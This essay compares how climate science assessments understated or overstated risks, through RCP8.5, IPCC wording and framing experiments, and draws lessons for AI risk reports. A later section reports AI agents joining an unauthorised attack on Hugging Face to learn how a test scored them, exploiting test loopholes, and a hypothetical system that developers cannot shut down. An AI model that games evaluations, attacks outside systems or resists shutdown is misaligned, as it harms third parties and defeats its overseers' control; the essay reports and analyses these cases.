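While testifying in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen began to suspect that his colleagues were holding back their concerns in public. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen couldn't, although glaciologists had told him privately that they were very worried about the ice sheets.

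In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that the habits of his profession lead scientists to understate risks. He wrote that journals more readily accept papers that include caveats and avoid bold claims, and that scientists who played down the danger seemed to win more research money. After he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group. Critics usually accuse climate scientists of the opposite, raising alarm to win grants. Hansen's evidence was mostly personal, and he admitted that he could not prove his case.

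*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that scientists value restraint and therefore want more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. It calls this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Fear of being wrong would not explain the tendency by itself, because it should make scientists equally wary of overstating and understating a risk.

In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because they had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chlorine compound there. The chemistry was right, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman promised no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole did open in 2011, after an unusually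 long cold spell. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for understating a threat.

They also interviewed scientists who had worked on ozone. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the figures the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought the attacks on Ben Santer had made later authors more careful. These are only impressions. The evidence from the IPCC's 2007 report is firmer, because its authors have explained what they left out and why.

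### How the 2007 report left out rapid ice loss

Sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms, mountain glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice. In 2007, scientists could calculate fairly well how much ice the sheets would lose through surface melting, but they could not predict with any confidence how much would be lost if glaciers slid into the sea faster. In the decade before the report, observers had seen parts of West Antarctica change much faster than in computer models.

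According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors had four options:

- use the models anyway and explain their faults
- make several rough estimates and print them all
- leave out any speeding up of the ice and call the result a probable minimum
- assume that the ice would keep flowing at about its recent speed

They chose the last option and projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author, said that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, "but we dug our heels in" because the authors didn't know enough to give an answer.

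The summary of the IPCC's 2007 report stated that its range for sea-level rise excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and that faster flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper figures, or possibly more. But the 2001 report's range had gone as high as 88 cm, so many journalists reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. When the IPCC included faster ice flow in 2013, its range for the highest emissions scenario was 52 to 98 cm.

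Alley's refusal to guess was reasonable, because a Greenland glacier that had sped up slowed again around the time the report came out. The report's label for its range did more harm than the science behind it. Calling the same range a probable minimum would have shown readers which way it was likely to be wrong.

Hansen's own estimate shows the danger of overstating a risk. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade, for a total of about five metres by 2095. He acknowledged that he could not prove the doubling time. On his assumption, the ice sheets should have added about 2 mm a year between 2015 and 2025, but satellite measurements suggest they added little more than 1 mm a year. Ice loss could still speed up later in the century, but if the IPCC had published five metres as its central estimate, it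 would now be struggling to defend it.

### Old projections against later measurements

| What scientists projected or simulated | Projection or simulation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, IPCC 1996 | Almost 8 cm in 30 years | 9 cm |
| Sea level, IPCC 2001 | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year, 1993–2006 |
| September Arctic sea ice, models for IPCC 2007 | Loss of 2.5% a decade, 1953–2006 | Loss of 7.8% a decade |
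| Global temperature, 17 projections, 1970–2001 | 4 too warm, 3 too cool | 10 consistent with measurements |

Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's 1996 projection came within about a centimetre of the actual rise over three decades. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else, and its accuracy was partly luck. Regional projections have also erred in both directions, according to *A comparison between regional sea level projections and observations* (2026). They have tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from added water, such as melted ice.

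The models did worse on Arctic sea ice. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues showed in 2007 that the ice had shrunk since 1953 about three times as fast as the models simulated on average. The summer ice shrank to a record low that September and to another in 2012. Some scientists then overcorrected. Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University predicted in 2012 that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016, but it did not disappear, and the 2012 record still stood in 2025.

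Temperature is the best-studied case. A projection can fail because the climate model is wrong about the physics or because the modellers guessed wrongly how much people would emit. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore made two comparisons in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. The first compared projected warming directly with measured warming, and 10 of 17 projections were consistent with the measurements.

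In the second comparison they divided the warming by the increase in "forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A model with good physics should get the ratio of warming to forcing right even if its emissions forecast was poor. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which he presented to Congress, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Correcting for that reduces the excess to about a fifth, small enough for the projection to count as consistent.

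Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically overestimated or underestimated warming, which counts against a general theory of least drama. The theory fits the ice sheets and sea ice much better, perhaps because scientists understood them less well and so had more room to be cautious. It doesn't fit the 2007 assessment's error about Himalayan glaciers, which overstated how fast they would melt, even though the same assessment gave a cautious sea-level range.

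Some newer climate models project too much warming. Several models available for the IPCC's 2021 report implied that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 5°C, above the range the IPCC considered very likely. The IPCC used past warming and other evidence to narrow its temperature projections, while researchers who simply averaged all the models got too much warming. The IPCC also included a check of old forecasts, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, in its own report so readers could judge their accuracy.

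### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The most damaging overstatement in climate science came from a label given to the emissions scenario RCP8.5. In this scenario, published in 2011, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, coal use grows fivefold and the world warms by nearly 5°C. Researchers built it to represent about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, they also wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of their scenarios.

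Many climate scientists and journalists called the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if the world were heading there. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5. In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting it as the most likely outcome.

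Some researchers defended the RCP8.5 scenario. ICCI's *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* summarises a 2020 paper in which researchers found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and expected thawing permafrost and other effects missing from the models to add more. But this close match was a weak guide to 2100, because emissions scenarios differ little in their first years and diverge later.

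In April 2026 the researchers who design scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that such levels "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. They called plausibility a subjective judgement and declined to give any scenario a probability. Other researchers think RCP8.5 was never very plausible.

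In May, President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" and announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. The paper he was responding to did not come from the IPCC, and it revised a scenario of human behaviour without finding an error in climate physics. *RCP8.5*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that had sued over the first US climate assessment, argued that the scenario had propped up a "crisis" narrative and costly regulations. By August the White House was citing the scenario's implausibility to justify amending a finished national assessment.

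These critics exaggerated, but they were partly right. Scientists had described an extreme case as the expected one, and critics could prove it by quoting other scientists. The critics no longer had to dispute the temperature record or the greenhouse effect. A reader who checked their claim about RCP8.5 and found it correct might then believe their false claims too.

High warming is still possible. In the new middle scenario, which roughly follows current policies, Hausfather and colleagues expect about 2.8°C by 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 3.7°C and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. The new high scenario reaches about 3.3°C, or 3.5°C according to Eos. The wrong label also made climate policy look more effective than it was. Anyone starting from RCP8.5 would conclude that policy and technology had already prevented 1.7°C of warming, whereas Hausfather and colleagues estimate about 0.7°C,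 starting from the average of the no-policy scenarios.

The scenario lasted so long partly because research is slow. In the previous round, modellers took from 2015 to 2020 to turn emissions scenarios into finished climate simulations, and studies of floods or harvests came later. Assessors summarise what others have published, so they inherited a scenario that many energy researchers already doubted. A similar delay pushes AI assessments towards understating risk, because by the time researchers have tested a model and published the results, companies have usually released a stronger one.

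### What a consensus rule does to a range of opinions

Even if every expert reports an honest estimate, the rule for combining their views can make a report milder than most of them would like. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that, within five years, an AI agent will shut down part of a national power grid without being told to. Their answers are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 30%.

| Rule | What the report can print | What readers miss |
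|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree on a minimum | "At least 1%" | Nine experts think the chance is higher |
| Seven of the ten must agree on a minimum | "At least 5%" | Three experts put it at 15% or more |
| Print every estimate | 1% to 30%, with a median of 6.5% | Whose estimate is the best |

The average of the ten estimates is about 10%. A minister deciding how much to spend on protecting the grid would care about the average, because half of it comes from the two most worried experts. Under the unanimity rule, the minister would see a figure of about 1%.

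In principle, requiring unanimity weakens reassurances just as much. The most reassuring statement all ten would sign is "no more than 30%", which offers little reassurance. But authors rarely have to agree that something is safe. If they cannot agree on a warning, they can leave it out, and readers tend to assume that a danger missing from the report is small. Brysse and colleagues similarly think that consensus among scientists tends to hide dramatic outcomes. Governments can then remove more of these outcomes when they approve the text.

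Publishing the full range of estimates has drawbacks too. A hostile official can quote the 30% as proof of alarmism, and a campaigner can quote it as what "experts say". Whoever picks the ten experts can also widen the range by inviting one more person with extreme views. The authors should therefore explain how they chose the experts and give the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates. If the person who said 30% expected a safeguard to fail and the person who said 1% expected it to work, the minister knows to check how reliable that safeguard is.

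### The IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence

The IPCC tries to prevent a different problem, which is that one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 95%. It gives the words fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
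| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors rate their confidence separately, in five steps from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how far the studies and experts agree. Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. A person who rolls an ordinary die can have very high confidence that a six is unlikely. Someone might also judge it unlikely that a new kind of AI system will deceive its developers, but with low confidence, because few people have studied the question.

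In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Their interpretations were closer to the intended ones when the numbers appeared beside the words.

A bigger difficulty for severe risks is that the IPCC normally gives a probability only when it has enough confidence in it. The worst outcomes are often the least studied, so they may not get one. Roughly this happened in 2007 with the risk from fast-moving ice.

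### Outcomes that are unlikely but severe

By its sixth assessment, the IPCC had found a better way to present the risk from ice sheets. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because scientists did not understand some of the ways ice sheets might collapse. In the graph *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900*, the IPCC drew this possibility as a separate dashed curve outside the shaded likely ranges, and explained that it had low confidence in the projections behind the curve.

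Someone planning a beach café can ignore the dashed curve, but someone planning a nuclear power station on the same coast probably shouldn't, because the station may stand for a century and a flood could be disastrous. Both can use the same graph because it shows the extreme case separately from the forecast.

But the curve also depends on SSP5-8.5, a very high emissions scenario that researchers now consider implausible. So the outcome requires both very high emissions and an unusually fast collapse of the ice, each of which is unlikely. Assessors who describe an extreme case should list every condition it depends on, or they may repeat the mistake of RCP8.5.

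AI risk assessors could treat loss of control the same way. The main text would cover what agents already do, how often, and under what safeguards. A separate passage would describe a system that its developers could not shut down, the abilities it would need, and the defences that would have to fail. Critics who call such risks speculative could then dispute specific assumptions.

### How the AI reports' statements have held up

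Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, which affects assessors as well as governments. Assessors who include only well-documented harms will miss dangers from models that came out last month, but including everything that might happen would fill the report with guesses. The 2026 edition of their report separates risks that are already causing documented harm from those that are uncertain but could be severe. Even for documented harms, the data can be thin. For example, there is plenty of evidence that criminals use AI for fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how often they do.

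The writers are vaguer about the future. They call it "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. That range covers nearly every possible future, so almost no later event could contradict it, though it may be an honest summary of expert opinion. To make the 2026 edition more specific, the writers did use scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

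Statements about what AI can do are easier to check, and both editions contain some that later events have tested.

| Edition | Statement | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI systems could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity | Two models took over a simulated company network in every completed run |
| January 2025 | Existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control; experts disagreed about the next several years | About 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face |
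| February 2026 | Leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in long tasks | Agents completed long chains of steps in a hacking test |
| February 2026 | Models increasingly recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them | Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test scored them |

The first statement was reasonable at the time but badly out of date within two years. Even allowing for the limits of that test, taking over a whole network is far beyond "medium complexity".

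The second has held up better, because OpenAI did contain its agents after the Hugging Face attack. But the attack made the question less theoretical, and the report was right to describe the disagreement among experts rather than average their views.

The 2026 edition reported that agents could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Attacking a network is a different task, so nobody can use the hacking test to update that figure. But the systems had clearly become better at continuing after a setback, at least in hacking.

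The warning about tests was the most accurate, though perhaps too mild. Bengio and colleagues feared that tests might miss dangerous abilities before a company released a model, but in July 2026 the damage happened during the test, before any release.

So far, these few statements have proved too cautious, like the Arctic sea-ice simulations, rather than too extreme, like RCP8.5. Reticence probably explains only part of this, because even an accurate description of a fast-moving technology will look cautious a year later. OpenAI announced its o3 model after the writers had finished the first edition, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. His team later published shorter updates between the full editions. Readers could also see how old the evidence was if each capability statement came with a date, the name of the model and the test conditions.

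### The case that the AI reports overstate

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that an ability demonstrated in a laboratory may take decades to change the world, because businesses and governments adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Tests also tend to measure what is easy to score, so a model that passes a law exam can still be a poor lawyer. On this view, an accurate list of rising test scores can still lead readers to overestimate the danger.

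The adoption figures only partly support the critics. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But the critics' argument is mainly about high-stakes uses, such as letting AI run a hospital, rather than everyday ones, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe. The break-ins of 2026 are a better reason to doubt the critics' optimism, because an agent that escapes from a test can do damage before any hospital has adopted it.

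Critics can also question how the reports treat missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That justifies caution, but it doesn't show that a novice could develop such a weapon. Journalists may report "could not rule out" as "can", much as others treated RCP8.5 as a forecast. Much of the evidence on AI-assisted hacking also comes from AI companies, which may benefit from making their products sound powerful. Assessors should say which findings independent researchers have confirmed.

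Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it harder to claim that Bengio consulted only people who share his fears, though it doesn't mean they agree with every sentence. The Bush White House's review of the IPCC in 2001 similarly gained credibility from having a well-known critic on the committee.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting probabilities on human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because they have records of millions of houses, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike because they understand orbits. Nobody has comparable records or theory for extinction from AI, so a figure such as 10% may reflect little more than how worried someone feels. This is a serious objection to publishing a range of expert estimates, because collecting unreliable estimates doesn't make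 them reliable.

The objection is weaker for events that will soon either happen or not. Assessors could ask experts how likely an agent is to break into an outside company during a test in the next year, or how likely a model is to pass a particular hacking test. The next edition could print the old estimates beside the results, as the IPCC did with its temperature projections. If events with an estimated chance of 30% happened about three times in ten, readers would have some reason to trust the experts' next estimates. If they hardly ever happened, critics could fairly say that the experts exaggerate.

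## Choosing a frame: co-benefits, security and what each leaves out

After deciding how strongly to state a risk, assessors still have to decide which aspect of it to present first. Communication researchers call it "reframing" when someone presents the same finding in terms of another concern, such as health, jobs or national security, usually to reach people who reject the original framing. For example, if a team found that an AI model could copy anyone's voice from ten seconds of audio, the team could open its summary in several ways.

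| Frame | Invented opening |
|---|---|
| Safety | "Developers can't yet reliably stop people from using voice models for fraud." |
| Security | "A foreign agent could pose as a senior officer on the telephone." |
| Child protection | "A stranger could ring a child in a parent's voice." |
| Innovation | "Customers won't bank by telephone if they can't tell who is speaking." |

All four could be true, and the finding is the same in each. But each would interest a different ministry and suggest a different remedy, so the choice of frame affects both whether anyone in a government reads the report and what the government does with it.

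A co-benefit is a gain from a policy other than reducing the risk the policy targets. Researchers can measure co-benefits, so assessors can use them more easily than slogans. Burning less coal, for example, cuts carbon dioxide and also the soot and smog that kill people nearby. Jason West and colleagues estimated in 2013 that strong cuts in emissions would prevent about 1.3 million premature deaths from air pollution in 2050. An assessor can report that number while still discussing climate change. But a government interested only in those deaths could fit filters to its coal power stations, which would clean the air without cutting carbon dioxide. Similarly, a government that cares about AI only because of its effect on children might require age checks for chatbots and ignore biological weapons.

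### What happened when researchers changed the frame

In December 2010 Teresa Myers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 American adults to read one of three articles about climate change. The articles had the same structure and length, but one focused on the environment, one on public health and one on national security. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them feel hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope and the least anger. The security article produced the most anger, particularly among the two most sceptical groups, who made up about 31% of the sample.

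The two sentences that angered these sceptics most were both about security, and one cited a Pentagon review, although campaigners had assumed that conservatives would listen to generals. Myers and colleagues suggested that the sceptics may have felt someone was using a cause they cared about to promote one they didn't. The sceptics may also not have believed the security claims. The main results describe how readers felt about sentences, though, and a reader who feels hopeful about cycle paths may still oppose a carbon tax.

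Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants described what their society would be like if people acted on climate change, and said whether they would vote for green politicians, save energy or give away part of a cash prize. Those who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. Among people who accepted that climate change is real, these expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important was. The links also appeared among 908 people who doubted that climate change is real. Expected reductions in pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, had the weakest links.

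This was a survey, so it can't show that talking about economic progress would change a sceptic's mind. People who already want to act may expect better results from acting.

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, gave each of 1,664 Americans one justification for climate policy: lower climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health. None of the alternatives to climate risk made a statistically significant difference to support, even among sceptics. In one of the study's two experiments, the largest effects among people who didn't think climate change was serious were negative, although these could have been due to chance.

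Bernauer and McGrath thought that most people had heard such arguments long before the experiment and had chosen news that suited what they already believed. They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, because promoting a new one would take money and attention away from other uses. Their explanation may apply less to AI, because many people have weaker opinions about it.

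Most experiments also present a frame without an opposing message. Aaron McCright and colleagues tested economic, security, religious and health frames alongside a message that denied climate change. The four frames had little or no effect, but the denial message reduced belief in climate change, especially among conservatives. Assessors of AI risk who use security arguments should expect opponents to respond with security arguments of their own.

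### How large the effects are

*Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) pooled 76 experiments involving about 76,000 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread). They affected support for policies less than belief in climate change.

To turn that into percentage points, suppose half of a country supports a policy and opinions follow a bell curve. If a message moves everyone 0.08 standard deviations towards support, support rises from 50% to about 53%. If support starts at 80%, the same shift raises it to about 82%. Two or three points might matter in a close referendum, but they wouldn't persuade a party that had decided to oppose the policy.

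Researchers also disagree about which frame works best. Nan Li and Leona Yi-Fan Su combined ten studies in 2018 and found small to medium effects for environmental, economic and moral frames but almost none for health, the frame that had done best in Myers's experiment. Part of the problem is that journals prefer positive results. *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments* (2024) covers 121 experiments, most of which reported significant effects. It also re-analyses ten studies in which the frame seemed to affect supporters of different parties differently, and finds that those differences often disappear after controlling for voters' other characteristics. One experiment is therefore not enough to show which words persuade conservatives.

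In the largest test so far, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, raising the average score by 2.6%. This doesn't mean that 2.6% of people changed sides. The effects were largely limited to people who weren't sceptical to begin with. None of the messages or exercises made people work harder at a task that led to tree planting, and several made them do less.

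### Seventeen years of military climate assessments

Officials who decide whether an assessment keeps its budget are in a very different position from survey respondents. They read reports for a purpose, have superiors to satisfy, and may have to defend the spending to a hostile legislature. None of these experiments measured what keeps such officials supportive. The US military's climate work is a better guide to that.

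In 2007 eleven retired generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier" in a report for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. They meant that droughts and floods would worsen conflicts that had other causes. Early the next year George W. Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, signed a defence law that required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its strategy.

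Framing climate work as a security issue did not protect all of it. The CIA opened a climate centre in 2009 and closed it in 2012, after Republicans in Congress tried to defund it. In 2014 the House of Representatives voted 231 to 192 to bar the Pentagon from spending money to act on the National Climate Assessment or the IPCC's reports, but the ban never became law.

The security frame had its best result in Donald Trump's first year as president. A Republican congressman proposed deleting from a defense bill a requirement for the Pentagon to report on climate threats to its bases. The House rejected his proposal by 234 votes to 185, with 46 Republicans in the majority. That December Trump signed the bill, including its statement that climate change is "a direct threat to the national security of the United States". The same Congress probably would not have put that statement in an environmental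 law.

Officials then complied but said as little as they could. The *Washington Post* found that a December 2016 draft of a survey of military sites used the phrase "climate change" 23 times, while the version sent to Congress in January 2018 used it once. A year later the Pentagon reported that 53 of 79 important bases were vulnerable to repeated flooding, but left out the ranking of the most endangered bases that Congress had asked for. The White House also planned a panel under William Happer, a physicist who disputes mainstream climate science, to re-examine whether climate change threatened national security. Fifty-eight former military and security officials objected, and the plan was never carried out.

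The protection failed in Trump's second term. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in March 2025 that his department "does not do climate change crap", and the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies, including some on climate and migration. That month, the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment for the first time in more than a decade. Hegseth still allowed staff to assess weather risks and strengthen bases. Congress had written that task into law in 2018, using the words "extreme weather events" and "changes in environmental conditions".

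The security frame kept most of this work going for about 17 years, four of them under a president who called climate change a hoax. By 2025, only the part that a base commander would want under any government remained. That part left out most of what makes an assessment useful, since an engineer who can study storms but not how they are likely to change will probably build for past storms. The health frame did no better with officials. In April 2025 the government laid off the staff of the climate and health programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had run since 2009.

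### Wording and support for oversight of AI

Good experiments on AI wording are still scarce. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI rules whose features varied at random. Participants preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, and international rules to national ones. Those who thought AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Ideology did not shape support for government regulation, although the researchers had expected left-leaning participants to favour it more.

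Polls also give little sign that security wording wins more support than other wording. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, 88% of American voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security, and 87% for the well-being of children and families. Mentioning China doesn't reverse the preference for safety over speed that Gallup found in 2025. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, although Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats.

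The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has the most detailed figures by party. The institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards, against no regulation | 82% | 77% |
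| A formal review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Government testing for national security | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% |
| International coordination on standards | 55% | 49% |

Republicans seem to like security proposals somewhat more than Democrats do. But the proposals differ in policy as well as wording, so the table can't show the effect of wording alone. About a third of the sample was Republican, and by a rough calculation, a gap between the parties would have to be at least about ten points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only the gap on export controls is that large.

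In the same poll, 57% of voters wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no rules on AI, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with safety, security and job protections. The wording of the ban was identical in both cases. This 19-point difference is several times the usual effect of a new frame. Assessors who want readers to take a finding seriously may do better to set out realistic options than to reword the finding.

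Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The team wants to mobilise the public. Its method ranks messages only against one another, so even the lowest-ranked one might persuade some people.

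The political consultancy Engagious tested longer arguments on groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. In July 2026 the script for AI safety cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard of. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), catastrophic risk then stopped sounding like scaremongering. The groups were small and the consultants didn't assign scripts at random, so other differences between July and August may have contributed. Still, assessors can use this method without spin, because describing documented incidents is already part of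 their job.

Conservatives in these groups also preferred specific measures, such as a duty to report incidents, over "more regulation" in general. Participants supported the six measures in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe, which should reassure assessors who think they must frighten readers to get their attention.

Assessors cannot use every frame that works. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 British adults from a little-known publisher, tested five policy messages. Only one, about reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. Assessors who opened a report with that message could hardly claim to be neutral on policy.

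Much less is known about officials. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Republican support for government oversight of AI rose markedly between the two surveys, towards a majority. This happened without anyone reframing the risk for them, though many had probably tried ChatGPT by then.

### What the security frame costs

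Secrecy is the most immediate problem for people who write public reports. In 2011 the CIA refused a Freedom of Information Act request for its climate centre's studies, saying that all of them were classified. Outside scientists couldn't check that work or build on it, and the centre closed the following year. The AI testing institutes face the same problem as they move closer to intelligence agencies.

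Security agencies sometimes have evidence that nobody else could collect. During the 1990s the US Navy released sonar measurements that its submarines had taken under the Arctic ice since 1958. In 1999 Drew Rothrock and colleagues used them to show that the ice had thinned by about 40%. An AI institute could similarly publish how often a model helped with an attack while keeping the details of the attack secret.

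The security frame also tends to turn a shared danger into a contest with an enemy. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes managing risks from identifying threats, and concludes that risk management allows more lasting cooperation. A threat usually implies an adversary, and in Washington that adversary is China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the race with China as an argument against rules at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, wanted the United States to win by out-innovating China, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The article argues that the same race narrative reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

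An assessment organised around rivalry will spend more pages on which country is ahead and on flaws in the other side's models. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and the company has close ties to the American industry. The public may care less about the rivalry than politicians do. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

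In December 2021, Ireland and Niger asked the UN Security Council to treat climate change as a matter of international security. Twelve of the 15 members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the resolution. India also voted against it, arguing that climate policy belonged in the treaty talks, where every country has a seat. These governments had approved IPCC summaries for decades, but they would not accept the same subject in a forum where a few powers decide. An international AI assessment that presented itself as a security exercise could lose Chinese and Indian experts for similar reasons.

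A security frame can also miss harms that have no attacker. The Pentagon counted flooded runways, but it had no reason to count old people who died in heatwaves. When the British institute put "security" in its name, it gave up work on bias. *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (Thian, 2025) quotes critics who complained that safety had also covered transparency and responsible use. A security frame also leaves little room for jobs or for children who become attached to chatbots, the two subjects that did best with the public in Trippenbach's test, so it may please a defence minister but make the report less interesting to voters.

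An innovation frame has a different weakness, which is that it can make limits harder to defend. When the American institute put "innovation" in its name, Carvao (2025) noticed a contradiction in the commerce secretary's promise to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. An assessor working under such a promise would find it awkward to report that a standard was useful because it limited innovators.

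### The case for a narrower subject

Supporters of the security frame can accept these drawbacks and still argue that a narrow report that keeps coming out is worth more than a broad one that a minister shuts down. The military record partly supports them. The Pentagon's staff had kept working through the first Trump administration, so it could publish a full climate risk analysis in October 2021, nine months after President Biden took office. A government that had dismissed everyone would have needed years to hire new staff and collect the missing data. In Britain, the renamed institute kept loss of control in its remit and received more money.

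But narrowing an assessment's subject doesn't guarantee that it will survive. The American AI centre was limited to "demonstrable" security risks, and its reports on the safety of particular models stopped anyway. An institute may also struggle to resume work on the subjects it drops, because the experts find other jobs and nobody collects the data in between.

The argument is strongest for a testing institute that one minister can close. It is much weaker for an international report that no single government controls, because its authors would be dropping subjects to satisfy a government that can withdraw but can't stop them. They also don't need to narrow the report to hold readers' attention. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe didn't distract people from immediate harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did.

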